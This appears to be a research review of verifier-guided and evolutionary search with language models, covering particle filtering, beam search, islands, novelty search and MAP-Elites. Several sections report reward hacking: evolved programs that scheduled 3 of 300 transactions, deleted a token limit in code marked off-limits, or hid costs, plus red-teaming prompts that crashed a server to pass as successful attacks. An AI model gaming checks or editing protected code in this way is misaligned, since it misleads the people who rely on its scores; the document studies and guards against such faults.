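The largest gain came on AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems. Allowed up to 12,000 tokens per answer, Qwen3-1.7B solved 26.6% with ordinary particle filtering, 28.8% with best-of-N and 38.9% with the new method. At 4,000 tokens, ordinary particle filtering was slightly ahead, at 20.0% against 18.9%.

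The differences were mostly small on easier problems. Tests on four other benchmarks used 128 problems each, so one problem changes a score by 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 60.2% to 66.4% on MATH500, a gain of eight problems, but the 7B model gained only one. Averaged over several sizes of particle set, the 7B model rose from 19.8% to 25.1% on AIME 2025 and fell from 21.6% to 21.0% on AIME 2024. Look-ahead improved scores further in most tests with the Qwen3 models.

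The pattern fits premature convergence, since longer answers go through more rounds of selection in which the candidates can lose variety. The advantage also shrank as the number of particles grew. Giannone and colleagues say their method can reduce overconfidence but can't correct "a consistently inaccurate signal".

### When more search finds fewer solutions

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with independent sampling on coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution. At every step, beam search generated eight continuations of each partial solution it had kept. Two kinds of verifier guided the search: a process reward model and a model that estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer.

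With one finished solution per problem, the search was well ahead, leading by more than 20 points on school mathematics problems when guided by the process reward model. That lead had disappeared by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search trailed by about 5 points. On the harder MATH problems, the search guided by the other verifier fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. This comparison counts only finished solutions, so it leaves out most of the text that the search generated and discarded.

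The search did worst on the most difficult MATH problems, where it should have been most useful. Using the same verifier, it led by 7 points with one solution but trailed by 24 points with 32 solutions. The deficit grew to 33 points when the training data contained no problems of that difficulty.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures step by step. They called a partial solution valid if at least one of several continuations reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of the unsolved problems, the search had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. Independent sampling can't fail this way, because it doesn't use a score to choose which partial solutions to continue.

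Yu and colleagues improved selection by making it partly random. They drew 8 of 64 partial solutions, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen, and measured how often the draw included at least one valid solution. On the most difficult problems, a temperature of 0.1 improved on strict ranking by 5 points, and a temperature of 10, at which the verifier's scores barely affect the choice, improved on it by 11. This measure favours variety, since one valid survivor is enough. If a fifth of the 64 are valid, a blind draw of eight includes at least one of them more than 80% of the time, whereas strict ranking can fill all eight places with one flawed approach that the verifier scores highly.

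These results don't contradict the success of particle filtering. A problem counts as solved under coverage if the right answer is anywhere in the set, but most users need one answer, and choosing it from 32 independent samples is a separate problem. Yu and colleagues also used deterministic selection, older 7-billion-parameter models, and verifiers trained partly on noisy labels. They did not test larger verifiers.

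### Backtracking

Small errors in a process reward model can also add up over a long answer when the search has no population. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. A model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and an answer is correct if it contains no *c*. The ideal sampler writes *a* and *b* equally often. Suppose the verifier is exact except that it overrates every partial answer ending in *a* by 10%. If the search picks each letter with probability proportional to its score, it chooses *a* 52.4% of the time.

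The difference is hard to see over 100 letters, but over 10,000 letters the search produces about 5,238 a's, while the ideal sampler produces 5,000, give or take 50. Almost none of the search's answers would be typical of the ideal sampler.

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out how small such errors need to be. With perfect scores, a partial answer's score equals the average score of its possible continuations one step later. The Bellman error measures how far a real verifier departs from this. If it shrinks in proportion to 1/T for an answer of T steps, the compute needed for particle filtering grows only polynomially with T. With larger errors, it can grow exponentially. Over 100 steps, 1% errors in the same direction compound to a factor of 2.7, and 5% errors to a factor of 131.

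Rohatgi and colleagues' VGB method lets the search erase steps. At each move, the search stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise, it adds a step or erases the last one. The weight for adding a particular step is the model's probability of writing it times the score of the answer with that step added. The weight for erasing is the score of the current partial answer.

The search therefore moves to an overrated partial answer more often, but the inflated score also makes it more likely to erase that answer's last step. In the long run the two effects cancel, so finished answers appear with the right frequencies, provided that partial answers' scores are off by at most a bounded factor and finished answers' scores are exact.

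The guarantee requires a lot of computation. For an answer of H steps, the basic version needs roughly H³ moves, and a known modification reduces this to about H². The experiments were also small. In one, a language model trained from scratch completed strings of 32 brackets, and no tested setting of two simpler methods beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. In another, a model with half a billion parameters wrote tests for a Python function. VGB came closer than step-by-step sampling to the desired mix of test lengths, but not to the desired mix of data types.

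If a reward model also scores the finished answers, its errors on those answers don't cancel. The search still avoids compounding the intermediate errors, but it ends up sampling answers at the frequencies the final scores imply. If those scores favour an exploit, backtracking will follow that preference more closely.

### Sharing, crowding, islands and restarts

Evolutionary computation has several older methods for countering the loss of variety. They aim to keep more than one line of search going, which is a separate ability from crossing a region of low scores to reach a better peak. *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes* (2022) measures the two abilities separately.

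Fitness sharing divides each candidate's score by the number of candidates close to it, usually giving nearer ones more weight. Suppose one peak scores 9 and another scores 3. With 75 candidates on the first and 25 on the second, every candidate has a shared score of 0.12, so selection in proportion to shared score keeps both groups. Without sharing, the lower peak would soon be empty. A language-model version needs some way to tell which answers are similar, such as comparing their final results or the tests they pass.

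In crowding, a new candidate competes for a place only with the existing candidate most like it, so a successful algebraic proof can't push out the geometric ones. The simplest version for text compares each rewrite with the draft it came from and keeps the better of the two. This protects different approaches, but an exploit that any draft can pick up, such as a flattering opening sentence, will still spread to all of them.

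Islands divide the population into groups that breed separately. With tournaments of two, an island of 20 converges in six generations, faster than a population of 100, but each island converges on its own best member. Migration controls how fast a candidate spreads from one island to another. If five islands form a ring and each sends a copy of its best candidate to the next every ten generations, a new top scorer needs up to 46 generations to fill all five, compared with nine in a single population of 100.

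FunSearch and Mind Evolution both use islands. The equivalent in search over partial answers is to run several beam searches or particle filters independently. Puri and colleagues tested this on 100 mathematics problems with a one-billion-parameter model and found that separate groups of 16 particles scaled better overall than one large group.

Restarts replace a converged population with a new one. FunSearch does this when it resets the worse half of its islands, which works well with its exact scores. With a faulty verifier, the same rule would spread exploits. If one of ten islands has found a top-scoring exploit, and each reseeded island copies the best program of a random survivor, the expected number of islands with the exploit doubles to 2 at the first reset, then reaches about 4 at the second, 7 at the third and 9 at the fourth.

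Golowich and colleagues analyse a different kind of restart, in which the program discards some whole runs of a particle filter. The higher a run's overall weight, the more likely the program is to keep its result. With this method, the sampling error falls exponentially as particles are added if every partial score is within a fixed factor of the truth. This result, too, assumes exact scores for finished answers.

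Weaker selection is the simplest remedy. Goldberg and Deb suggest starting with weak selection and strengthening it later, so that the search has time to get minor features right. They warn that selection slow enough to avoid nearly all mistakes is probably too slow to be practical. Entropic Particle Filtering also strengthens selection over time, by lowering the temperature as the answer nears its midpoint.

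### When variety weakens the verifier

All these remedies assume that more variety gives selection better material. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *Fixing the Broken Compass* that more variety can also make a reward model less accurate. When they raised the sampling temperature to make a model's answers more varied, best-of-N accuracy fell steadily, while coverage and majority-vote accuracy held up until the temperature passed about 0.9. The right answers were still in the pool, but the reward model picked them less often.

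Tree search showed a similar pattern. Accuracy was highest with about five branches at each point and a depth of three to five steps, and wider or deeper trees did worse. The effect isn't universal, though. Puri and colleagues found that the accuracy of particle filtering changed little between temperatures of 0.4 and 1.0.

Li and colleagues suggest that unusual answers lie outside the reward model's training data. For most questions, the highest-scoring wrong answer appeared fewer than five times among the samples. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if most wrong samples have rare answers, the top-scoring one would usually be rare even if the scores were random.

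The CRISP method groups the samples by final answer and adds up the scores in each group. It then starts the next round of samples with steps from high-scoring solutions in the leading groups, which deliberately narrows the search. If almost all samples agree, it stops and returns the most common answer.

Adding up scores is the reverse of fitness sharing. Suppose ten samples give the answer 12 and score 0.6 each, while one gives 15 and scores 0.9. Best-of-N returns 15. Fitness sharing would reduce the score of each 12 to 0.06, favouring 15 even more. CRISP adds the scores for 12 to get 6.0 and returns 12. Sharing suits a correct score, because the number of samples at each peak adds no information about which peak is higher. When the score is unreliable, adding up is suitable as long as wrong answers tend to disagree with one another. If most samples share a misconception, adding up their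 scores makes the mistake harder to overturn.

With a process reward model, CRISP raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH to 67%, compared with 62% for best-of-N. With a reward model that scores only finished answers, CRISP reached 49% and best-of-N reached 47%, both below the 57% from a majority vote that used no reward model.

### Islands that share a verifier

The benefit of islands depends on how their results are used after the search. Suppose each new candidate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit that outscores every honest candidate. A single population of 100 produces 5,000 candidates in 50 generations, and the chance that at least one is an exploit is 99.3%. Five islands of 20 with no migration produce the same total, so the chance is the same. If the program returns the highest-scoring candidate from any island, it returns an exploit as often as it would with the single population.

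The islands preserve candidates that don't exploit the verifier for a while. Each island has a 63% chance of finding an exploit within 50 generations, so in 90% of runs at least one island has not found any by then. A person who read the best candidate from each island could still choose one without an exploit, whereas in the single population the exploit would usually have taken over long before. But the islands all use the same verifier, so each can find the exploit without migration. After 200 generations, all five have found it in 91% of runs.

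## Exploits in evolutionary search driven by language models

The earlier examples assumed that a search would sometimes find an exploit and that selection would then spread it. Both happened in logged runs with language models. Oved and colleagues used gpt-5-mini to write programs for five tasks under three evolutionary methods, with 40 runs per method on each task and 200 programs per run. The methods were OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which also evolves its own selection rule; and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. For comparison, they sampled 8,000 independent programs per task, with only the task description in the prompt.

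### A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions

In one task, a program must order 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of them. The scorer measured speed but did not count the transactions, so this schedule scored about five times as high as the best one from independent sampling.

The exploit then spread about as fast as expected from the takeover times. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score.

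Oved and colleagues caught the exploit by rerunning programs and counting the transactions. They went through each search run in order and reran only programs that scored higher than the best one that had already passed this check, which took about six repeats per search run instead of 200. They then credited each search run with its best complete schedule, and dropped three in which all the top programs were exploits. AdaEvolve's best score fell from 5.06 times that of independent sampling to 1.02 times. OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02 times, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

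The table shows what the audit found on all five tasks. A run counts as affected if its own best program had the fault.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 | Running the program again and counting transactions |
| Cloudcast (sending data between cloud regions cheaply) | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 | Running the program again and counting deliveries |
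| Cloudcast | A working plan with an understated price | 2 of 113 | Comparing the plan's network data with the original |
| PRISM (allocating servers to language models) | A system that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | The share of requests served, already in the logs |
| Circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 each | The scorers already validated every output |

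Running a program again helps only if the second run adds a new check. The Cloudcast simulator calculated prices from network data that the candidate program returned, so a program that changed this data was charged a fraction of the true cost. The program still delivered everything it was supposed to, and running it again gave the same low price. The best program EvoX found was one of these, and removing it cut EvoX's lead over sampling from 8% to 5%.

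The two geometry tasks used the same model and the same three methods, and no exploit won in any of their 240 runs. Five tasks are too few to prove that differences between the scorers explain why exploits won only on the other tasks, but that is the obvious explanation. The missing checks weren't difficult to write. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends computer-systems tasks for this kind of search partly because correctness is easy to check, for example by confirming that a load balancer schedules every task, which is the kind of check the transaction scorer lacked.

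How often exploits appear also depends on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning transaction schedules they checked were complete, though the stated price was wrong for three Cloudcast winners.

### Missing checks in other searches

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to save memory in language models. A model stores intermediate results for every token in its prompt, and the evolved programs select which tokens' results to keep. In two of four runs, the search deleted the few characters of code that cut the ranked list of tokens to its permitted length. The programs then kept the results for every token, even when set to discard 88% of them.

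The two programs scored 95.6 on a benchmark where a model with its full memory scores 95.7. That was suspiciously close, so Poudel and colleagues looked at which tokens the programs had kept. The evaluator had never compared the length of the list of kept tokens with the limit. With the missing characters restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, below the 84.6 of the project's best rule.

The same exploit appeared in a longer run, in code the researchers had marked as off limits. At iteration 1,073 the search had a legitimate program that scored 90.7, close to the project's best rule at the same compression. By iteration 1,264 a program that kept every token and scored 95.6 had replaced it, and the search had discarded the legitimate one. The off-limits markers were only comments in the file. OpenEvolve didn't reject edits outside the permitted block, and its default prompt didn't mention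 the markers to the model. Poudel and colleagues report the earlier program as the run's result. Their evaluator now checks the number of tokens at every stage and treats a wrong number as invalid output, which earns no score.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. It describes reward hacking as a frequent failure but gives no rate. In one case, the search produced a new kind of list with its own definition of length, which worked because the evaluation function used the length the object returned without checking it. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

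The AlphaEvolve interface includes a critique agent, a language model that reads the setup before a run and looks for known loopholes. It caught common ones, but new ones still appeared during the search. The mathematicians mostly judged progress from the score chart and the objects and pictures the programs produced. Reading the code was rarely practical, since a run can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. Many participants started with short trial runs and corrected the evaluation function before starting a run of several days.

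Changing a score to give the search more guidance can also make the score easier to exploit. One participant was looking for a small set of planes that together slice every edge of a shape. The score changed only when the number of planes changed, which gave the search almost no guidance. The participant asked about giving partial credit for slicing most of the edges, but pointed out that in this kind of problem a 99% solution may look nothing like a complete one. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions without settling on one. But if the penalty is too low, an incomplete solution with fewer planes scores highest.

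Noise in the scores can mislead these searches even when there is no loophole to exploit. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The search tried about 2,500 designs, training each one and scoring it by its errors on validation data. Training starts from random numbers, so a design's score depends partly on luck, and the search kept designs that had scored well by chance.

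Kramár and colleagues think much of the large early improvement came from this luck, because the gains were smaller on separate test data than on the validation data. They reduced the noise by training each design from several random starts. The final design still improved on the type of probe the search had started from, with a weighted test error of 2.5% compared with 3.5%.

The team also used AlphaEvolve to write prompts that test the safeguards. In early runs, some prompts scored well only because they were so long that they crashed the server, and the scorer counted a missing response as a success. Counting missing responses as failures reduced the problem. Repeated evaluation would not have helped, because a prompt that reliably crashes the server would keep scoring well.

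### Small edits and full rewrites

A language model can vary a program by editing a few lines or rewriting the whole file. Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods while testing OpenEvolve and two similar systems on ten computer-systems tasks. They report that full rewrites made reward hacking significantly more frequent and more subtle, and support this with examples rather than counts.

On PRISM, a full rewrite deleted the variable that held the graphics memory limit. The new program caught the resulting error and kept running, so the limit no longer applied. The evaluator did not check memory use separately. On Cloudcast, a rewrite cut the cost by 90% by leaving out some of the data, which was possible because nothing confirmed that all the data had arrived.

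Their explanation is that small edits can be confined to one part of the file, leaving the limits and the delivery code out of reach. The cache experiments show that this protection works only if the restriction is enforced. OpenEvolve was making small edits there too, and one of them changed code outside the permitted block. Capping edit size would not have stopped the exploit, because it was only a few characters long.

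A program can exploit an evaluator through its output even when it can't change the evaluator's code. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but that function received the list with its own definition of length as an ordinary return value. Cheng and colleagues also describe a program that had to spread the work of a model's many specialised parts, called experts, evenly over several processors. It achieved a good balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. The evaluator needed to require at least one running copy of every expert, whatever kind of edit had produced the program.

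Restricting a search to small edits can also leave it stuck, as on the greedy program in the coin problem. The freedom to make larger edits lets a search escape a deceptive path, but it also lets the search delete a memory limit. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and switching to rewrites when the search needs more variety, after removing any code that the search has no reason to change. That seems sensible, but the checks on the output matter more, because they guard against exploits from both kinds of edit.

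### From code to learned verifiers

Ordinary code computed the scores that selected these exploits. Most of the faults were missing conditions, and adding one rule fixed each of them. The exploits were also easy to notice, with a score five times the baseline, a compressed model that performed as well as an uncompressed one, or a 90% cut in cost.

Neither advantage is likely to carry over to reward models. A developer can't stop a reward model from overrating confident mistakes by adding a line of code, and its errors may produce a gradual rise in score instead of a jump. *MaxProof*, from the Chinese AI company MiniMax, gives an example from training. While developing its M2 series, the company trained a model to write mathematical proofs, with a language model as the only judge. It later compared the judge's scores with those of an independent scorer. The share of proofs that the judge rated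 highly but the independent scorer rated poorly rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%.

Over the same period, the average proof grew from 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and between 70% and 80% of proofs came to use the same headings. Some proofs glossed over the hardest step with a phrase such as "it can be shown". These results come from training, so we can't use them to predict how often a search with fixed weights would produce such proofs. But they show what a learned judge can reward, and each of these features could raise a score gradually without looking suspicious.

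The effect of selection does carry over from the code cases. The search that discarded a genuine cache rule in favour of a fake one compared only their scores, so it would still have kept the fake one if a reward model had supplied the same scores.

### Evolution under a learned verifier

MaxProof is also a direct test of evolutionary search with a learned verifier. It is the procedure that MiniMax's later model, M3, uses to solve olympiad problems. M3 writes the proofs, checks them and repairs them. In a typical configuration, the search works as follows:

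1. M3 writes 32 independent proofs.
2. It checks each proof four times. The program combines the results into a score between 0 and 1, and M3 adds a one-sentence summary of the proof's idea and its main problem.
3. The program picks four high-scoring proofs that differ from one another. M3 revises each in two ways, once by repairing the existing argument and once by starting again from a new direction. The prompts include summaries of other attempts.
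4. M3 checks the eight new proofs, and the program adds them to the pool. The search repeats steps 3 and 4 for at most ten rounds, so a full run produces 112 proofs.
5. A knockout tournament chooses the answer. M3 compares two proofs at a time, and the majority of three votes decides each match.

MiniMax treats false acceptances, in which the verifier passes a wrong proof, as the main danger. As one safeguard, the checking prompt tells M3 to separate what the proof states from what M3 has worked out itself. Without this instruction, a strong verifier can fill a gap in a proof with its own reasoning and then pass it as complete. MiniMax says this instruction produced some of the largest gains, but gives no figures.

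A second safeguard is that a proof with a perfect verdict stays in the pool but no longer serves as a parent. A falsely accepted proof therefore has no children, whereas in most evolutionary searches it would have the most. Its summary may still influence other proofs.

The search also stops early only when at least two proofs have passed all four checks. Suppose every proof in a full run is wrong, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of passing all four. At least one passes in 43% of runs, but two or more pass in only 11%. If the chance is 2%, the figures are 90% and 66%. The rule is therefore much more useful when false acceptances are rare. It helps less than in this calculation if the errors are related, since two revisions of the same parent may contain the same gap, and M3 may miss it both times.

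The rule only determines when the search stops. If only one wrong proof passes, the search continues to the tenth round, and that proof then enters the tournament as one of the four highest scorers. There it may face a correct proof that received a lower score. The tournament can reverse that ranking, because comparing two proofs is a different test from grading each one alone. But M3 does both the grading and the comparing, so a gap that it consistently misses could go undetected at every stage.

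With this procedure, M3 exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. MiniMax also tracked six problems round by round, using a separate grade out of 7 for each proof. Some problems already had a full-score proof among the first 32, while on others the best grade in the pool kept rising as the search revised its proofs.

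That rise is weaker evidence about the verifier than it looks, because the best grade in a growing pool can never fall, even if the verifier chooses parents badly. The medal-level results are more informative, since they depend on the proofs the search finally returned. They show that evolution under a learned verifier can produce correct work when the search is short and the developer has worked hard to avoid false acceptances. MiniMax doesn't report how many wrong proofs passed during the search, or how well M3 would have done with the same computation spent on independent proofs. Olympiad proofs also have a fairly clear standard of correctness, which most tasks for reward models lack.

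### Evolution and sampling at equal cost

If independent sampling gives equally good results, there is less reason to accept the risks of repeated selection. Oved and colleagues' comparison, in which evolution led by 5% or less on 12 of 15 pairings of task and method, suggests that it often does. Giving both sides the same number of tokens, rather than the same number of programs, explains only a small part of that result. Evolution's average lead was 9% with equal programs and 7% with equal tokens, which gave sampling about six times as many attempts. More samples were adding little by then, since the last doubling added nothing on circle packing and at most 3.6% on any task. Removing exploits made a much larger difference on transaction scheduling, where AdaEvolve's lead had been more than 400%.

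Evolution's advantage depends on the model as well as the task. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution led by 17 to 26% on the Heilbronn problem and by 1 to 7% on circle packing, much as it had with gpt-5-mini. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, it led by 30% on average and by more than 50% on Cloudcast. These comparisons also used equal token budgets and audited programs.

It also depends on how the search divides its budget between separate runs and iterations within each run. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, varied both. On one task, the method that was worst with a single run was best with forty. On another, the ideal number of iterations was well below common practice, so the money would have been better spent on more runs. The study also cites two papers from 2026 that question elaborate evolutionary systems. Gupta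 and colleagues found that no configuration was best in every case on a fixed budget, and Beck and colleagues argue that a search can drop the archive and just sample edits to the best verified solution.

Xing, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* that, for most such systems, researchers report only the best of many runs and don't describe how the others turned out. A rare exploit can then become the headline figure. Only 3 of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs ended with an exploit, but those 3 were enough to produce the fivefold lead.

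It is still unknown whether evolution finds more exploits than sampling for the same number of tokens, because none of these studies counts exploits in both. In the transaction data, the best evolved score of about 21,300 was 5.06 times the best sampled score, which must therefore have been about 4,200. So no sampled program seems to have used the exploit, unless the researchers had already removed it from the sampling results. But evolution produced only three affected runs in about 820 million tokens, or one for every 270 million, and the whole sampling pool for this task used about 38 million. Even if sampling found exploits just as often per token, a pool of that size would probably contain none.

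The answer probably depends on how many steps an exploit takes. If a single attempt can produce it, and a fresh sample is as likely to do so as an evolutionary proposal, sampling will find it about six times as often for the same money. Evolution has the advantage when an exploit is built up one part at a time. In the earlier example of an exploit with three features, repeated rewriting succeeded in about half of runs, while independent sampling with six times as many attempts would succeed in about 0.2%.

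Many exploits of code take a single step, such as returning a list that is too long. Exploits of a reward model seem more likely to build up in parts, since extra length, familiar headings and a confident tone can each raise the score a little. We should therefore expect evolution to find more exploits than sampling when the verifier is a reward model, but nobody has measured this.

The evidence is clearer about what happens after a search finds an exploit. In a pool of independent samples, an exploit doesn't affect the other samples, so removing it leaves the next-best program on top. In an evolutionary run, the exploit becomes a parent and takes places that legitimate programs would have held. Oved and colleagues could still recover a good schedule for AdaEvolve because they had 40 separate runs, and the exploit was absent from most of them.

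## Novelty search and quality-diversity archives

In the runs where exploits spread, every program competed with every other on a single score. Two methods from evolutionary computation loosen that competition. Novelty search ignores the score and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Quality-diversity search keeps the best candidate found for each of many kinds of behaviour, so a high scorer displaces only candidates that behave as it does. (Fitness sharing and islands also preserve variety, but the score still decides which candidates become parents.)

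Novelty search and quality-diversity archives help when the score is correct but following it leads the search away from good solutions. Using them with a learned verifier is risky because candidates that are new to the search are often unlike anything in the verifier's training data, so the verifier may score them wrongly.

### Novelty search

The method first appeared in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008), and *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the full argument. The 2011 paper illustrates deception with a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together. A companion chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less useful the score is as a guide to reaching it.

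The designer first chooses a behaviour descriptor, a list of numbers that records what a candidate does. For a robot in a maze, it can be the coordinates of the place where the robot stops. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to the k nearest behaviours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

where the μᵢ are its k nearest neighbours in the current population and in an archive. A candidate enters the archive permanently if its novelty is above a threshold when it first appears. Without the archive, the search could earn novelty again by returning to a region that it had explored and left.

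With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 3 metres from its three nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2. A robot that stops exactly where three others did has a novelty of 0, even if that is beside the goal. Selection and mutation work as usual, with novelty in place of fitness. The program still checks whether each candidate has reached the goal, but uses the result only to end the search.

### The maze and the walking robot

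In the maze experiment, a neural network steers a simulated robot that can sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The search used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with small networks and adds nodes and connections. Lehman and Stanley compared a version guided by fitness, defined as how close the robot finished to the goal, with one guided by novelty. They designed the mazes with dead ends that lead towards the goal, so a robot stuck in one gets a good fitness score. In the harder maze, the only route to the goal passes through places with much lower scores.

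Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search reached the goal after significantly fewer evaluations than fitness-based search did.

The second experiment evolved controllers for a two-legged walking robot. A score based on distance favours early robots that fall as far forward as possible, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search instead rewards falling in a new way. Once it has found a few ways to fall, the easiest new behaviour is to stay upright for longer. Its controllers walked significantly further than those evolved with the distance score.

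These results show that dropping a deceptive score can help a search reach the goal. The mazes were built to be deceptive, so the results don't show how often this helps, and Lehman and Stanley say the method is no panacea. The simulator also measured exactly where each robot ended up, so the score that novelty search ignored was correct, and so was the test of success it still relied on.

### Large behaviour spaces and the choice of descriptor

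Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search need not wander forever through new behaviours, because most tasks limit what a candidate can do. A robot's body and the laws of physics allow only so many movements, and many different networks end up at the same place in the maze. NEAT also tries simple networks before complex ones, so the search tends to find simple behaviours first. Novelty search still did well when Lehman and Stanley gave the descriptor more dimensions.

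The objection still has some force. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, cite later work in which novelty search did badly in very large behaviour spaces. They also cite several proposals that combine novelty with performance for this reason.

The descriptor can also contain much of the designer's knowledge about the answer. Suppose novelty search runs on the ten-block trap with the total number of ones as its descriptor. There are only 41 behaviours, and only the best string has 40 ones, so a search that finds every behaviour must find that string. If the descriptor instead lists the number of ones in each block, there are about 9.8 million behaviours. And if the best string were a particular pattern with 20 ones, the total would be almost useless as a descriptor, because about 138 billion strings have that total.

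Text isn't limited by a body, as a robot's behavior is, and it has no obvious coordinates. One option is an embedding, a list of numbers from a neural network that places similar items close together. *Evolve to Inspire* (Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues, 2025) uses image embeddings in WANDER, a novelty search over prompts for an image generator. A language model rewrites a prompt, the generator makes a picture from it, and the new picture replaces the least novel one in the pool if it is more novel.

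The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct pictures a set contains, was 3.6 for WANDER and 1.8 for QDAIF, a quality-diversity method. Much of the gain came from giving the language model a specific instruction for each rewrite, such as changing the lighting. Without these instructions, WANDER's score was 2.6.

WANDER has no quality score, and about one picture in 100 drifted away from the subject of the original prompt. Inch and colleagues also tried using vision models to sort the pictures into the categories that quality-diversity search requires, but the models could not do it consistently.

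### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites, the quality-diversity method that Mouret and Clune describe, puts the score back but limits what it decides. Suppose an engineer wants fast robots of many shapes:

1. The engineer chooses a performance measure, such as speed, and some features, such as height and weight. Dividing each feature's range into ten intervals gives a grid of 100 cells.
2. The program generates random designs, measures their speed, height and weight, and puts each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, only the fastest stays.
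3. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a child by changing that cell's occupant, called its elite, or by crossing it with another elite.
4. It measures the child's speed and features.
5. The child takes its cell if the cell is empty or the occupant is slower. The program then discards the old occupant.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget runs out. The result is the whole grid.

Some cells may stay empty, because no robot has that height and weight or because the search never found one.

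Competition within cells lets the search cross a region of low scores. On the four-bit trap, 0000 scores 3 and a string with a single 1 scores 2, so an ordinary search rejects the change. If the number of ones defines the cells, 0001 competes only with other strings that have one 1, so it stays in the archive and its descendants can reach the cells for two, three and four ones. Starting from 0000 and flipping one random bit at a time, MAP-Elites needs about 26 children on average to reach 1111.

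That is more than the 16 possible strings, so the method is pointless for one block. With ten blocks, there are about a trillion possible strings, and the method needs about 5,400 children to get from 40 zeros to 40 ones if the total number of ones again defines the cells. As with novelty search, this depends on a very convenient choice of feature.

Searching one cell can also improve the results in another, because a design that performs poorly in its own cell may have a child that becomes the best in a different one. This is known as goal switching. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better candidates for each cell than a separate search for that cell did.

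The grid also partly protects against a wrong score. In the variant of the trap where 1111 has a true value of 0 but still scores 4, the linkage-learning search lost every other string. MAP-Elites still has 0000, with a true value of 3, in its own cell. Someone who checks all five elites will find it, but a program that returns only the highest scorer will return 1111.

### Scores in unfamiliar cells

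This protection weakens if the verifier makes larger errors in some cells than in others, which is likely if some cells contain kinds of answers missing from its training data.

Suppose the search tries 100 independent candidates in each of two cells. In the familiar cell, errors have the same standard deviation as true values, as in the first example of the winner's curse, so the elite scores about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8. In the unfamiliar cell, errors have three times that standard deviation, so the elite scores about 7.9 but has a true value of only about 0.8. The cell where the verifier is less reliable therefore looks more promising in the grid.

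MAP-Elites picks parents at random from all filled cells, so it doesn't concentrate on a cell with an inflated score. But many versions favor high-scoring parents, and users tend to look at the highest scores first.

### Rainbow Teaming

Two cases in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand and published accounts, describe failures in language-model systems that use MAP-Elites. The collection selects for surprising behaviour, so it is not evidence of how often such failures occur.

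Rainbow Teaming, by Samvelyan and colleagues, searches for varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that its developers can find weaknesses. The first version scored each prompt by the probability a classifier assigned to the model's answer being unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but it also found prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with ineffective prompts.

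Dividing the archive into cells gave no protection, because prompts in many cells could exploit the same weakness in the classifier. The replacement rule may have made things worse. A new prompt must score higher than the cell's occupant, and the score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. If the classifier gives a useless prompt a score of 1, no working prompt can displace it. Limiting competition to each cell protects weak but promising candidates from stronger ones elsewhere, but it also protects useless prompts with high scores.

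The team switched to a language model that compares two candidates directly, and Dharna and colleagues report that this was more resistant. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) tests both versions on Llama 2-chat 7B, an older open-weight model. When the safety classifier Llama Guard provided the score, the archive stopped changing once scores reached their maximum, whereas with pairwise comparison new prompts kept replacing old ones. The final method's archives had a success rate of at least 90% against three sizes of Llama 2-chat, as judged by both GPT-4 and Llama Guard.

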